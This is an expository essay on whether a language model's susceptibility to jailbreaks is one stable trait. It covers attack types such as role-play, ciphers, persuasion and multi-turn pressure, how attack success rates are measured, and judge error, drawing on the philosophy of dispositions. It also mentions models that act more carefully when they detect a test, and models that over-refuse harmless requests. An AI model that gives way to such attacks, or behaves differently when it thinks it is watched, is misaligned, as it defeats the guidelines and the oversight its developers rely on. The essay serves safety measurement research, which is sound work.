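# Is a language model's susceptibility to abandoning its guidelines a stable trait?

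## What it means for a model to abandon its guidelines

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build these models train them to follow guidelines, which are rules of conduct such as refusing to help with a violent crime. A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes comply if the user words it cleverly, keeps pressing, or casts the model in a fictional role. Some models abandon their guidelines far more readily than others. It is less clear whether this susceptibility is one stable property that holds across different kinds of pressure or only a collection of unrelated weaknesses.

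### Where the guidelines come from

A model is first trained to predict very large amounts of text, which alone gives it little tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards by training the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

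Some developers now work from a long written document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution and uses it at several stages of training. Claude models write practice conversations, write answers that fit the document and rank possible answers, and all of this can be used to train later models. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts this at over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

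The other main source of guidelines is the system prompt, a text that the company or an app's developer places before the user's conversation and that the model processes afresh each time. Much of it is mundane, such as a line Lawfare quotes from the Opus 4.5 prompt about leaving out bullet points when a user asks for that. But a system prompt can also contain safety rules, and their effect varies a good deal between models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, added a safety reminder to the system prompts of two small models and ran thirteen attacks against each. The reminder reduced the attacks' success by 62% to 100% on Llama-3-8B, but by 0% to 78% on Mistral-7B, where the reduction against persuasion was about 1%. Xu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's underlying safety training was weaker, which left the reminder little to reinforce.

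### What counts as an override

An override is any case in which pressure from the input gets a model to act against its guidelines. A change of behaviour that the guidelines allow is not an override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rulebook, separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can lift, from defaults, which they can. The rule against abuse is a default, so a model that insults a user who asked for a roast is still following its guidelines. If a user pressures a model into helping make a bomb, that is an override because it breaks a hard rule.

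Most of the rules are defaults. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that they remained so when OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. The revision may make borderline cases harder to classify, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgment in situations that instructions do not address, and reasonable people can differ over whether a model used it. This is perhaps one reason research on overrides relies so heavily on flatly forbidden requests, where a refusal is plainly the right answer.

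A model can also break a guideline when nobody is trying to make it do so. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can lag behind the guidelines, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can never cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Attackers in effect search deliberately for such situations when they try to find a jailbreak, a way of wording or presenting a request so that the model breaks its guidelines.

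Attempts to make a model abandon its guidelines take four main forms. Role-play asks the model to speak as a character or write inside a story, where the usual rules seem not to apply. Disguised or encoded text changes how a request looks, for instance through misspelling or a cipher, so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. Persuasion uses techniques from human argument, such as appeals to authority, urgency or emotion. Long conversations move toward the forbidden request in steps that look harmless, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that later prompts can build on the model's earlier answers.

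Other papers classify attacks more finely. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into seven families by how they act on the model, and also includes false claims of administrator rights and prompts that bury a request under distracting tasks. Xu and colleagues also list seven types, but define several of them by how the attacker produces the prompt, such as by hand or with a second language model. The choice of classification matters because it affects how strongly a model's failures suggest a general weakness. Failing against two role-play prompts is weak evidence of one, since the two may be nearly the same attack, while failing against a role-play prompt and a cipher is better evidence.

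### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure susceptibility by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model broke its guidelines. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model. It takes the original request and the model's response and returns a verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With $S_k$ for the verdict on attempt $k$, the rate over $N$ attempts is

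$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. One study may count a single response per request, while another counts an attack as successful if any of many responses breaks the rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. The rate also depends on the judge. In the same paper's experiments, one translation attack scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

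Any such rate also needs a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues gave three small models 50 harmful requests without any attack. According to the judge that produced the 2.7% figure, Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B complied with none of the requests and Vicuna-7B complied with 24%, so some of an attack's apparent successes on Vicuna would have happened without it. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, to Llama 2. The same judge counted half of the requests as successes, although some of the responses were incoherent or off the point. A refusal may therefore be only the more likely of two outcomes, and susceptibility is a matter of degree even for one model and one request.

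### One weakness or many

The trait view is that a model's failures under different attacks largely reflect one stable property of that model. Susceptibility would then be a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. The patchwork view is that the failures are separate weaknesses, so one failure is a poor predictor of another. If the trait view is right, a tester can try a few attacks and predict the results of the rest fairly well. Under the patchwork view, those few results would reveal little about untried attacks, and fixing one weakness would leave the others in place.

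Some invented numbers make the contrast concrete. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, each face three attacks, and that the success rates (in %) follow the trait view:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

Now suppose that they follow the patchwork view:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average |
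|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 100 | 70 |

Each model has the same average in both cases, so ranking the models by average gives the same order. But in the patchwork case, a buyer who chose model A for its low average would have the worst of the three models against attack 1.

Correlation captures what the averages miss. It is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two sets of figures rise and fall together. For two attacks with success rates $x_i$ and $y_i$ on model $i$, and mean rates $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

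$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A model adds a positive amount to the numerator when it is weaker than average against both attacks or stronger than average against both, and a negative amount when it is weaker than average against one and stronger than average against the other. The denominator only rescales the result.

In the trait-like table, attack 2 always scores 10 points more than attack 1, and attack 3 another 10 points more. Each model therefore lies exactly as far from the mean under every attack, and all three correlations are 1.0. In the patchwork table, model A is 23 points above the mean for attack 1 and 53 points below the mean for attack 2, while model B is 37 points below the one and 47 above the other. The correlation between those two attacks is −0.89. Attacks 1 and 3 give 0.18, attacks 2 and 3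 give 0.30, and the average of the three is about −0.14. (With only three models, correlations this large can easily arise by chance. Real studies need many more.)

Real results can fall between the two tables. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and the models' average success rates ranged from 17% to 62%. Across all 78 pairs of attacks, the average correlation is about 0.51. A model that was weak against one attack therefore tended to be weak against others, but there were large exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest average, at 23%, yet one attack succeeded against it 1% of the time and another 79.5%. Ten models is a small sample, and part of the agreement may reflect how much safety work each developer had done by the time of release. A developer that fixes many separate weaknesses will produce a model that looks strong against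 attacks in general, even if no single property makes it resistant.

### Same models, same requests, same attacks

Cross-attack correlation measures whether the same models are weak under every attack. The trait and patchwork views disagree on this question, which is easily confused with two similar ones.

One of these is whether a given attack works on many models, which depends mostly on the attack. If attack 3 in the trait-like table scored 20 points higher against every model, it would look far more dangerous, but the correlations would stay at exactly 1.0. When an attack found on one model also works on another, which is called transfer, that is evidence that the models share a weakness. It does not show whether a model that is weak against one attack tends to be weak against others.

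The other question is whether different attacks on one model succeed on the same requests, which neither table shows. In the trait-like table, attack 3 succeeds against model C on 80% of requests and attack 1 on 60%. Attack 1 may succeed only on requests where attack 3 also succeeds, or it may succeed on every request where attack 3 fails, in which case the model gives way to at least one of the two attacks on every request.

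The gap becomes very wide with many weak attacks. Suppose ten attacks each succeed on 5% of requests. If they all succeed on the same requests, a person who tries all ten still gets only 5%. If their successes are independent, all ten fail on $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of requests, so at least one succeeds on the other 40%. Readers of a safety report that listed only the ten success rates couldn't tell which case applied, though about eight times as many requests are exposed in the second. Because attackers can try every attack, the combined success rate is often what matters most to a defender.

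Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this overlap using an attack in which a second language model rewords a request over several rounds. They tested three versions of the attack, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority, on Mistral-7B with 100 harmful requests. After three rounds, the versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. That combined rate would have been 69% if their successes had overlapped completely and 93% if they had been independent. After one round, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24%, and the combined rate was 48%, compared with 49% under independence. On this model, one version's failure on a request was hardly any reason to expect the others to fail on it.

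Their other case, an attack that hides the request in a made-up code, shows more overlap. Across 36 settings tried against Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting succeeded on under 3% of requests and the best on 17%, but 43% of requests succeeded in at least one setting. If the settings had succeeded independently at those rates, the combined figure would have been at least 62%, so they tended to succeed on the same requests. Even so, the combined figure was two and a half times that of the best single setting.

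These results probably overstate how different the weaknesses are. A model's answers can vary by chance, so a second try with the same wording might also have succeeded on some new requests. Maple and colleagues ran each of the three rewording versions in a single run, so their results can't distinguish separate weaknesses from chance variation. Low overlap also doesn't count against the trait view. A model could be generally weak, with each attack succeeding on its own random fifth of requests. It would then rank as susceptible on every test, but its failures would overlap no more than chance predicts.

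## What makes a tendency a disposition

If susceptibility is a disposition, it concerns what a model would do, including under attacks that nobody has tried on it. An attack success rate measures only what the model did in one test. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, set out what a claim about what a model would do requires. They draw on a long philosophical debate about properties such as fragility. That debate has identified several cases where a thing's behaviour under test is a poor guide to its dispositions, and some of these have close parallels in the testing of language models.

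### What the claim requires

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. Unlike its colour and shape, which anyone can see, its fragility concerns conditions that may never arise. Voudouris and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems, and add that a disposition is a stable feature of the system. For instance, a model has a low propensity to disclose information about explosives if it would rarely give unsafe instructions even in contexts with strong incentives to do so.

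The account has three conditions, which the authors take from earlier philosophers. The first is a causal basis: properties of the thing must combine with properties of the situation to produce the behaviour, as the glass's material combines with the force of the blow. Voudouris and colleagues write the relationship as a probability,

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ is the context and $\theta$ stands for the system's own properties. For an override, $v$ is the breaking of a guideline, $\pi$ covers everything about the request and its setting that affects the outcome, and $\theta$ is whatever makes this model more or less likely to give way. To measure the disposition, a tester keeps the model fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features of the context vary.

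An attack success rate reduces all this to one number, averaged over whichever contexts the tester chose. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to taking the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so they record the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the same tea might also score higher with a different set of indicators.

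A tester could get better evidence of a causal basis by taking one forbidden request, adding pressure in steps, such as a plausible reason and then a claim of urgency, and sending each version many times. The tester has to grade the pressure beforehand, perhaps with human raters, because if the grades come from how often each version works, the finding that stronger pressure works better is circular. A steady rise in compliance would then be good evidence that the pressure has an effect, even if nobody knows what happens inside the model.

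Dispositions must also come in degrees. Susceptibility meets this condition easily, as Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests to Llama 2 showed.

The last condition, comparability, is harder to meet. One glass can be more fragile than another even if the two have never faced the same blow. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A gives way 2% of the time when the user offers no reason, 10% of the time with a plausible reason and 40% of the time with a reason and a claim of urgency, while model B gives way 10%, 15% and 20% of the time. B gives way more often in the first two cases, but A does in the third. A tester could measure each model's disposition, but which model is more susceptible depends on the context. If models kept roughly the same order across different kinds of pressure, that would be evidence for an overall ranking.

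### One disposition or several

Meeting these conditions doesn't settle the dispute between the trait view and the patchwork view. A model that abandons its guidelines only when a request arrives in cipher still has a disposition to do so. On the patchwork view, a model has many such narrow dispositions, whereas on the trait view it has one broad disposition that shows under many kinds of pressure.

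Philosophers call a broad disposition of this kind multi-track. *Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter, 2013) uses the example of irascibility, since an irascible person may get angry when yelled at, politely told to wait or disagreed with. Vetter argues that no single "if" sentence captures such a property. A sentence that mentions only yelling leaves out outbursts with other triggers, and one that lumps all the triggers together is false of many irascible people, because some provocations leave them calm. Likewise, "it would abandon its guidelines if given a role to play" leaves out persuasion, while "it would abandon its guidelines if pressed" is false of most models, which resist many attempts.

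A further question is what, if anything, unites the tracks. The same question arises for poisons. Bird (2004) points out in *Antidotes all the way down* that some poisons attack the nerves while others block a metabolic pathway or damage an organ, and that an antidote to arsenic does nothing against cobra venom. Bird reports that the philosopher David Armstrong would go further and deny that being poisonous is a property at all, accepting only separate properties such as being a neurotoxin. Bird's poisons are different substances, but the weaknesses of a single model could also each have a separate cause. Such a model would fit the patchwork view even if it failed against every attack.

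One way to measure the degree of a broad disposition is to count cases. Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases. This account suits susceptibility because an attack success rate is already a proportion. It also explains why a single weak point, which they call an Achilles' heel, need not make a thing fragile. In their example, a sturdy concrete block withstands heavy blows but would break if it landed on one corner at just the right angle. The block isn't fragile, because that is one case among a great many.

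One difficulty for this account, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that it is very hard to say how to count the cases or how much weight to give each. This is worse for models than for concrete blocks because attackers look for the cases in which a model fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted one of Xu and colleagues' attacks almost completely but usually gave in to another. It is fairly robust if the attacks count equally, and much less so if attackers favour the one that works.

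### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disposition by which features of the context affect them. A capability varies with the demands of a task, as success at arithmetic varies with the number of steps. A propensity varies with incentives, which affect whether the system is inclined to do something rather than how hard it is. One of their examples is a model's tendency to give disallowed advice. They suggest varying how much the user justifies the request, how urgent the need or how vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. None of these affects the model's ability to write the advice. Handfield and Bird (2008) make a similar distinction in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* with the example of a non-smoker, who is capable of smoking but has no disposition to do it.

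Susceptibility to persuasion looks like a propensity, but susceptibility to a cipher is harder to classify, because a model has to decode the request before it can comply. A weak model may resist only because it can't read the cipher, and a more capable successor could then look more susceptible even if its inclinations were the same. Refusing also takes ability, because the model has to recognise the decoded request as one it would refuse in plain language. A low correlation between susceptibility to ciphers and susceptibility to persuasion might therefore reflect differences in ability, and would not rule out a common propensity.

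In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, among other faults, fail to separate propensity from capability. To limit this problem, they wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that wrong answers would mostly reflect a bias. They measured four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer without knowing, in six families of models, after pushing the models in one direction or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and adding capabilities improved the predictions. These results give some support to the idea that models have measurable propensities. But the researchers did not measure susceptibility to being overridden, and they had induced the biases they did measure.

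Their statistical model also allows for a propensity that can be too weak or too strong:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The number $a$ controls how sharply success falls at those limits, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The first $\sigma$ term shrinks towards zero if the propensity is too weak, and the second if it is too strong.

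Susceptibility may come from a more general readiness to go along with what the user wants, and a model can have too little of that readiness even if less susceptibility is always better. It would then refuse harmless requests that merely look harmful, which researchers call over-refusal. In the formula, a forbidden request sets only an upper limit on this readiness, so a test of it also needs harmless requests to set the lower limit. Without them, a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, even though it would be useless.

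### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers long analysed dispositions as conditionals, so that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) refuted this with an imaginary device, the electro-fink, which can cut the power to a wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would go dead if a conductor touched it. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) adds a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable as soon as anyone struck it. A disposition is finkish if testing for it would remove it.

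Lewis repaired the conditional by adding a clause about causes. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, if the glass kept it for long enough, would combine with the blow to make the glass break. The sorcerer's glass has such a property until someone strikes it, so it counts as fragile.

A language model that becomes careful when it recognises a test is a parallel case. It refuses testers but might answer an ordinary user who makes the same request. The parallel is imperfect because a fink removes the cause of the disposition, whereas a model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same throughout a conversation. The sorcerer also steps in whenever anyone strikes the glass, but the model becomes careful only when there are signs of a test. A glass that is tough in laboratories and fragile in kitchens would be a closer comparison. In the notation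 above, signs of a test are part of $\pi$. A tester who never varies them will measure the model's behaviour under observation and may mistake it for the model's behaviour in general.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. Packing material, for example, keeps a glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Bird calls this an "antidote", after the case of a person who swallows poison but survives because they have taken an antidote, which leaves the poison itself unchanged. A filter that blocks forbidden text in a model's output is also a mask. The model is as susceptible as before, so an attack that also gets past the filter will deliver the forbidden text to the user.

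Finks and masks can be hard to tell apart. Bird imagines an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he responds to provocation by taking a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, his irascibility is finkish, but if he bites his tongue, that is more like an antidote. A model that starts planning a forbidden answer in its reasoning and then declines to give it would be hard to classify for similar reasons.

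A mimic produces the response without the disposition. Handfield and Bird give the example of an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. The pot isn't fragile, but it would break if struck. Similarly, a model can produce useless text that a judge mistakes for compliance, as probably happened with some of the incoherent responses that Nguyen and colleagues collected.

Whether useless text is a mimic depends on what the study is meant to detect. Instructions too inaccurate to use are a false alarm if the concern is dangerous information, but even an incompetent attempt at a forbidden task is an override if the concern is whether the model keeps its guidelines. Lewis noticed that ordinary concepts also differ in which processes they count. A styrofoam dish is not clearly fragile just because a man who hates styrofoam would hear any blow to it and come to tear it apart. Yet HIV is plainly a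 lethal virus, even though it kills by leaving the body open to other infections.

### Whose disposition it is

The filter example raises the question of what exactly has the disposition. Handfield and Bird discuss a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism will drop them into the pile if radiation rises too far. The uranium alone has the disposition. The uranium together with the raised rods has it finkishly, because the fail-safe would remove the disposition before a meltdown. The whole system of uranium, rods and fail-safe doesn't have it, as long as the mechanism works.

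Voudouris and colleagues think a tester can properly measure the trained model on its own, the model with a system prompt, or the finished product with its filters and other tools, as long as the tester says which. The product matters most for judging what the public can obtain today. The underlying model matters if a filter fails, or if another company builds on the same model without one. They compare a model behind filters to a fragile glass in a protective box, which can still break if the box is shaken hard enough.

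Handfield and Bird would probably say that refusal training changes a model's dispositions rather than adding another protective layer, even though a model that had only learned to predict text would refuse much less. They describe Joon, who is lactose intolerant and takes the enzyme lactase with milk, and Jim, whose body makes its own. The enzyme is an antidote for Joon, who still has the condition, but Jim isn't lactose intolerant at all. By the same reasoning, a safety reminder in the system prompt is an outside aid to the bare model, whereas refusal training changes the model itself. If training makes a model reliably refuse a request, the model has no underlying disposition to comply with it.

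Other philosophers dispute the general principle. Lewis allows that a glass might be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics of Handfield and Bird's position. For a tester, keeping the layers apart matters most, because their effects don't simply add up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) calls the biases that a model brings to any prompt its "pre-deployment disposition". On its benchmark, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a permission in the prompt as a narrow exception, while Claude Haiku, Mistral and DeepSeek amplified it into something closer to an order. Extra instructions made Qwen 3 worse. These categories come from a single benchmark, but if they apply more widely, models ranked under one system prompt may rank differently under another.

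A tendency that comes from the prompt may also look different from one that comes from training. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models prompted to be paranoid treated this as a task and mixed safety disclaimers into their responses, while models trained to be paranoid gave paranoid responses without the disclaimers.

To find out whether susceptibility is a trait of models, it is probably best to test the trained model under a fixed and stated system prompt. Comparing finished products could be misleading, because a company with a very good filter may have a product that does well against every attack. The resulting correlation across attacks would look like support for the trait view even if the underlying models had quite unrelated weaknesses.

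### Willingness and recognition

Voudouris and colleagues sometimes use the word "willingness" for what incentives affect. The word suggests that a model recognises a request as forbidden and complies anyway, but this is only one way it can come to give a forbidden answer.

Suppose a model's guidelines forbid it to state the lethal dose of a certain drug unless the system prompt establishes that its users are clinicians. In one conversation, the model recognises the request as forbidden but answers after the user pleads. In another, the wording hides the request's purpose, so the model doesn't recognise it as forbidden and answers. In a third, a hospital's system prompt says that the users are clinicians, so the model rightly concludes that the rule doesn't apply. The model could give the same answer in all three conversations. The first two are overrides, but only the first is a case of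 willingness. Some cases are mixed, such as when a user falsely claims that the hospital has confirmed their job.

A tester can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the model refuses once the disguise is removed, and pleading makes no difference, the likely problem is recognition. If it refuses a plain request until the user pleads, incentives are the cause. If the model answers the clinicians, the tester can delete the hospital's statement and see whether it still does. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a disguised request is forbidden. A model that classifies the request correctly and still answers it probably has a problem beyond recognition, though it may fail to make the same classification when its task is to answer.

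Two models could each have a fairly general susceptibility for different reasons. One might be bad at recognising forbidden requests, so that it complies when they are disguised in many different ways but still refuses when a user openly tries to persuade it. Another might recognise nearly every forbidden request but comply whenever a user insists. Better recognition would fix the first model but do little for the second.

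One can also define "willingness" purely by behaviour. A model is then willing to break a rule to the extent that stronger incentives make it more likely to comply with a request to do so, with the difficulty of recognising the request held constant. This definition lets testers measure willingness without first deciding whether a model understands anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats belief in much the same way. It found that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, which was less true of early models. It also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

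The main objection comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on rules, which Handfield and Bird discuss. They describe a rule, "quus", that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who answers 5 when asked for 68 plus 57 may have made a mistake in addition or followed quus correctly, and their disposition to answer 5 is the same either way. Similarly, a model that refuses a request in plain text but answers it in cipher may be applying the intended rule badly, or it may be correctly applying a narrower rule that covers only plain text.

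Handfield and Bird think that if a lasting part of a person, such as a poor memory, interferes with following a rule, the person lacks the disposition to follow it, rather than having a disposition that is masked. Someone who insists that the person has both a disposition to follow the rule and a disposition to depart from it needs a reason to treat one of them as showing which rule the person is really following. A defender of the behavioural reading might say that a model is disposed to follow the intended rule and that a request in cipher masks this disposition. But the model's poor recognition of ciphers is presumably a lasting feature of its weights, so the same argument applies.

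The objection weakens claims about susceptibility less than claims about willingness. The developer has written the guideline down, so a judge can determine that an answer breaks it without knowing which rule, if any, the model was following. Behaviour is therefore enough to define an override and to measure how readily one occurs. Success rates alone can't establish that the model knowingly broke its rules.

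## Measuring susceptibility

A good measure of susceptibility should depend more on the model than on the details of the test. A single attack success rate often depends too much on the judge, chance and the attack's settings. Errors that affect some models more than others can create the appearance of a trait or hide a real one. If an error raises every model's rate by the same amount, it hardly matters to the dispute between the trait view and the patchwork view, because the correlations don't change.

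### Errors by the judge

When the judge is a language model, its verdicts depend on how researchers word its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave six models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. It counted between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing, and verdicts varied by far the most on requests that involved copyright.

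The order of the models was steadier. On average, the rankings from two versions of the instructions differed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve versions, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was judging its own responses) changed places. This much variation is acceptable in a study of correlations if its models differ widely in safety, but not if they are all about equally safe.

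Attacks make responses harder to judge because they can produce garbled or evasive text unlike the examples that developers used to check their judges. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had counted as harmful and asked people to label them. People labelled only 1,437 harmful, even though the labelling rules counted incompetent attempts to comply as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

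This was an unusually hard test, because it left out the plain refusals that judges rarely misread. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and found much better agreement. The best judge, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. But a judge that usually agrees with people can still inflate the success rate. On the set without refusals, one judge agreed with people on 85.5% of responses, yet people had labelled more than a third of its "successes" as failures. Most of the responses were failures, so even a modest error rate among them produced many false successes.

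The most serious problem for the trait question is a judge whose errors differ by model. Let $\alpha$ be a model's true success rate under an attack, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

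In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the second.

If a judge keeps mistaking one model's style of refusal for compliance, that model will look susceptible under every attack. This raises the cross-attack correlations, so the judge's error could easily pass for a trait of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite some evidence of this, a study in which two judges often misread Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Random errors instead add noise to every rate and pull the correlations towards zero.

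### Chance and the attack's settings

A model's answers vary because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Researchers can fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, but this doesn't always remove the variation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) cites a case in which GPT-4 Turbo's word probabilities varied between identical queries, even with a fixed seed and the randomness setting at zero.

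The amount of variation also depends on the judge. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent the same questions to the same online models more than once. The verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of questions on a benchmark that uses a trained classifier as its judge, and on 25% on one that scores answers by their similarity to reference answers. One online model's verdicts changed on about a third of questions in two months, far more than chance would explain. The company that hosted it had probably changed something without changing the model's name, in which case the two sets of results describe different systems.

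Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance and how the probability of success varies across requests. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on average. If every request has a 20% chance, nearly all will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If half of the requests have a 40% chance and the rest have none, only half will. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2. When they made its choice of words more random, the success rate for single attempts mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method by Feng and colleagues that estimates this variation from about 100 attempts and predicts the result of 1,000 attempts.

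The settings of an attack can matter even more than chance. Maple and colleagues propose two measures to publish beside the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. With $V$ for the set of settings, $S(v)$ for the requests on which setting $v$ succeeds and $P$ for all the requests, it is

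$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V} S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

Maple and colleagues calculated both for their rewording attack, with nine settings, and their made-up code, with 36:

| Attack | Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Rewording | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Made-up code | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
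| Made-up code | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Made-up code | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On every model, the best setting of the made-up code succeeded at least five times as often as the average setting. A paper that reported only the best setting would overstate how well the attack usually works.

Both measures depend on which settings the researchers try. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 code settings never succeeded, and leaving them out would lower the VSM from 0.80 to 0.66. Adding settings can increase Union Coverage but never reduce it, and mistakes by the judge also raise it. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time, 36 settings would produce at least one false success on about 30% of requests.

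The table also provides a little evidence on the main question. Qwen3-0.6B is weaker than Mistral-7B against rewording but stronger against the made-up code on all three measures (best rate, mean and coverage). The patchwork view would predict this reversal, but it could also reflect a difference in ability, because Qwen3-0.6B is very small and may often be unable to read the code.

### Splitting the variation

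Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can show how common such reversals are in a whole table of results. It splits each success rate into an overall mean $\mu$, a model effect $m_i$, an attack effect $t_j$ and a remainder $e_{ij}$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + m_i + t_j + e_{ij}$$

The remainder is the interaction, the part specific to one model under one attack. In the invented patchwork table at the start, the overall mean is 43%. Model A's average is 23 points below that and attack 1's is 7 points below, so without an interaction, A would give way to attack 1 about 13% of the time. In the table it gives way 60% of the time, and the extra 47 points are the interaction.

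Squaring the effects and adding them up over all nine cells gives each source's share of the total variation:

| Invented table | Model | Attack | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-like | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Patchwork | 29% | 4% | 68% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The model effects are equally large in absolute terms, but their share of the variation is much smaller in the patchwork table because that table has much more variation of other kinds.

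The trait view predicts that differences between models explain a large share of the variation in susceptibility and that the interaction between model and attack explains a small share. The patchwork view predicts the reverse. The share explained by the attack alone is irrelevant to the dispute.

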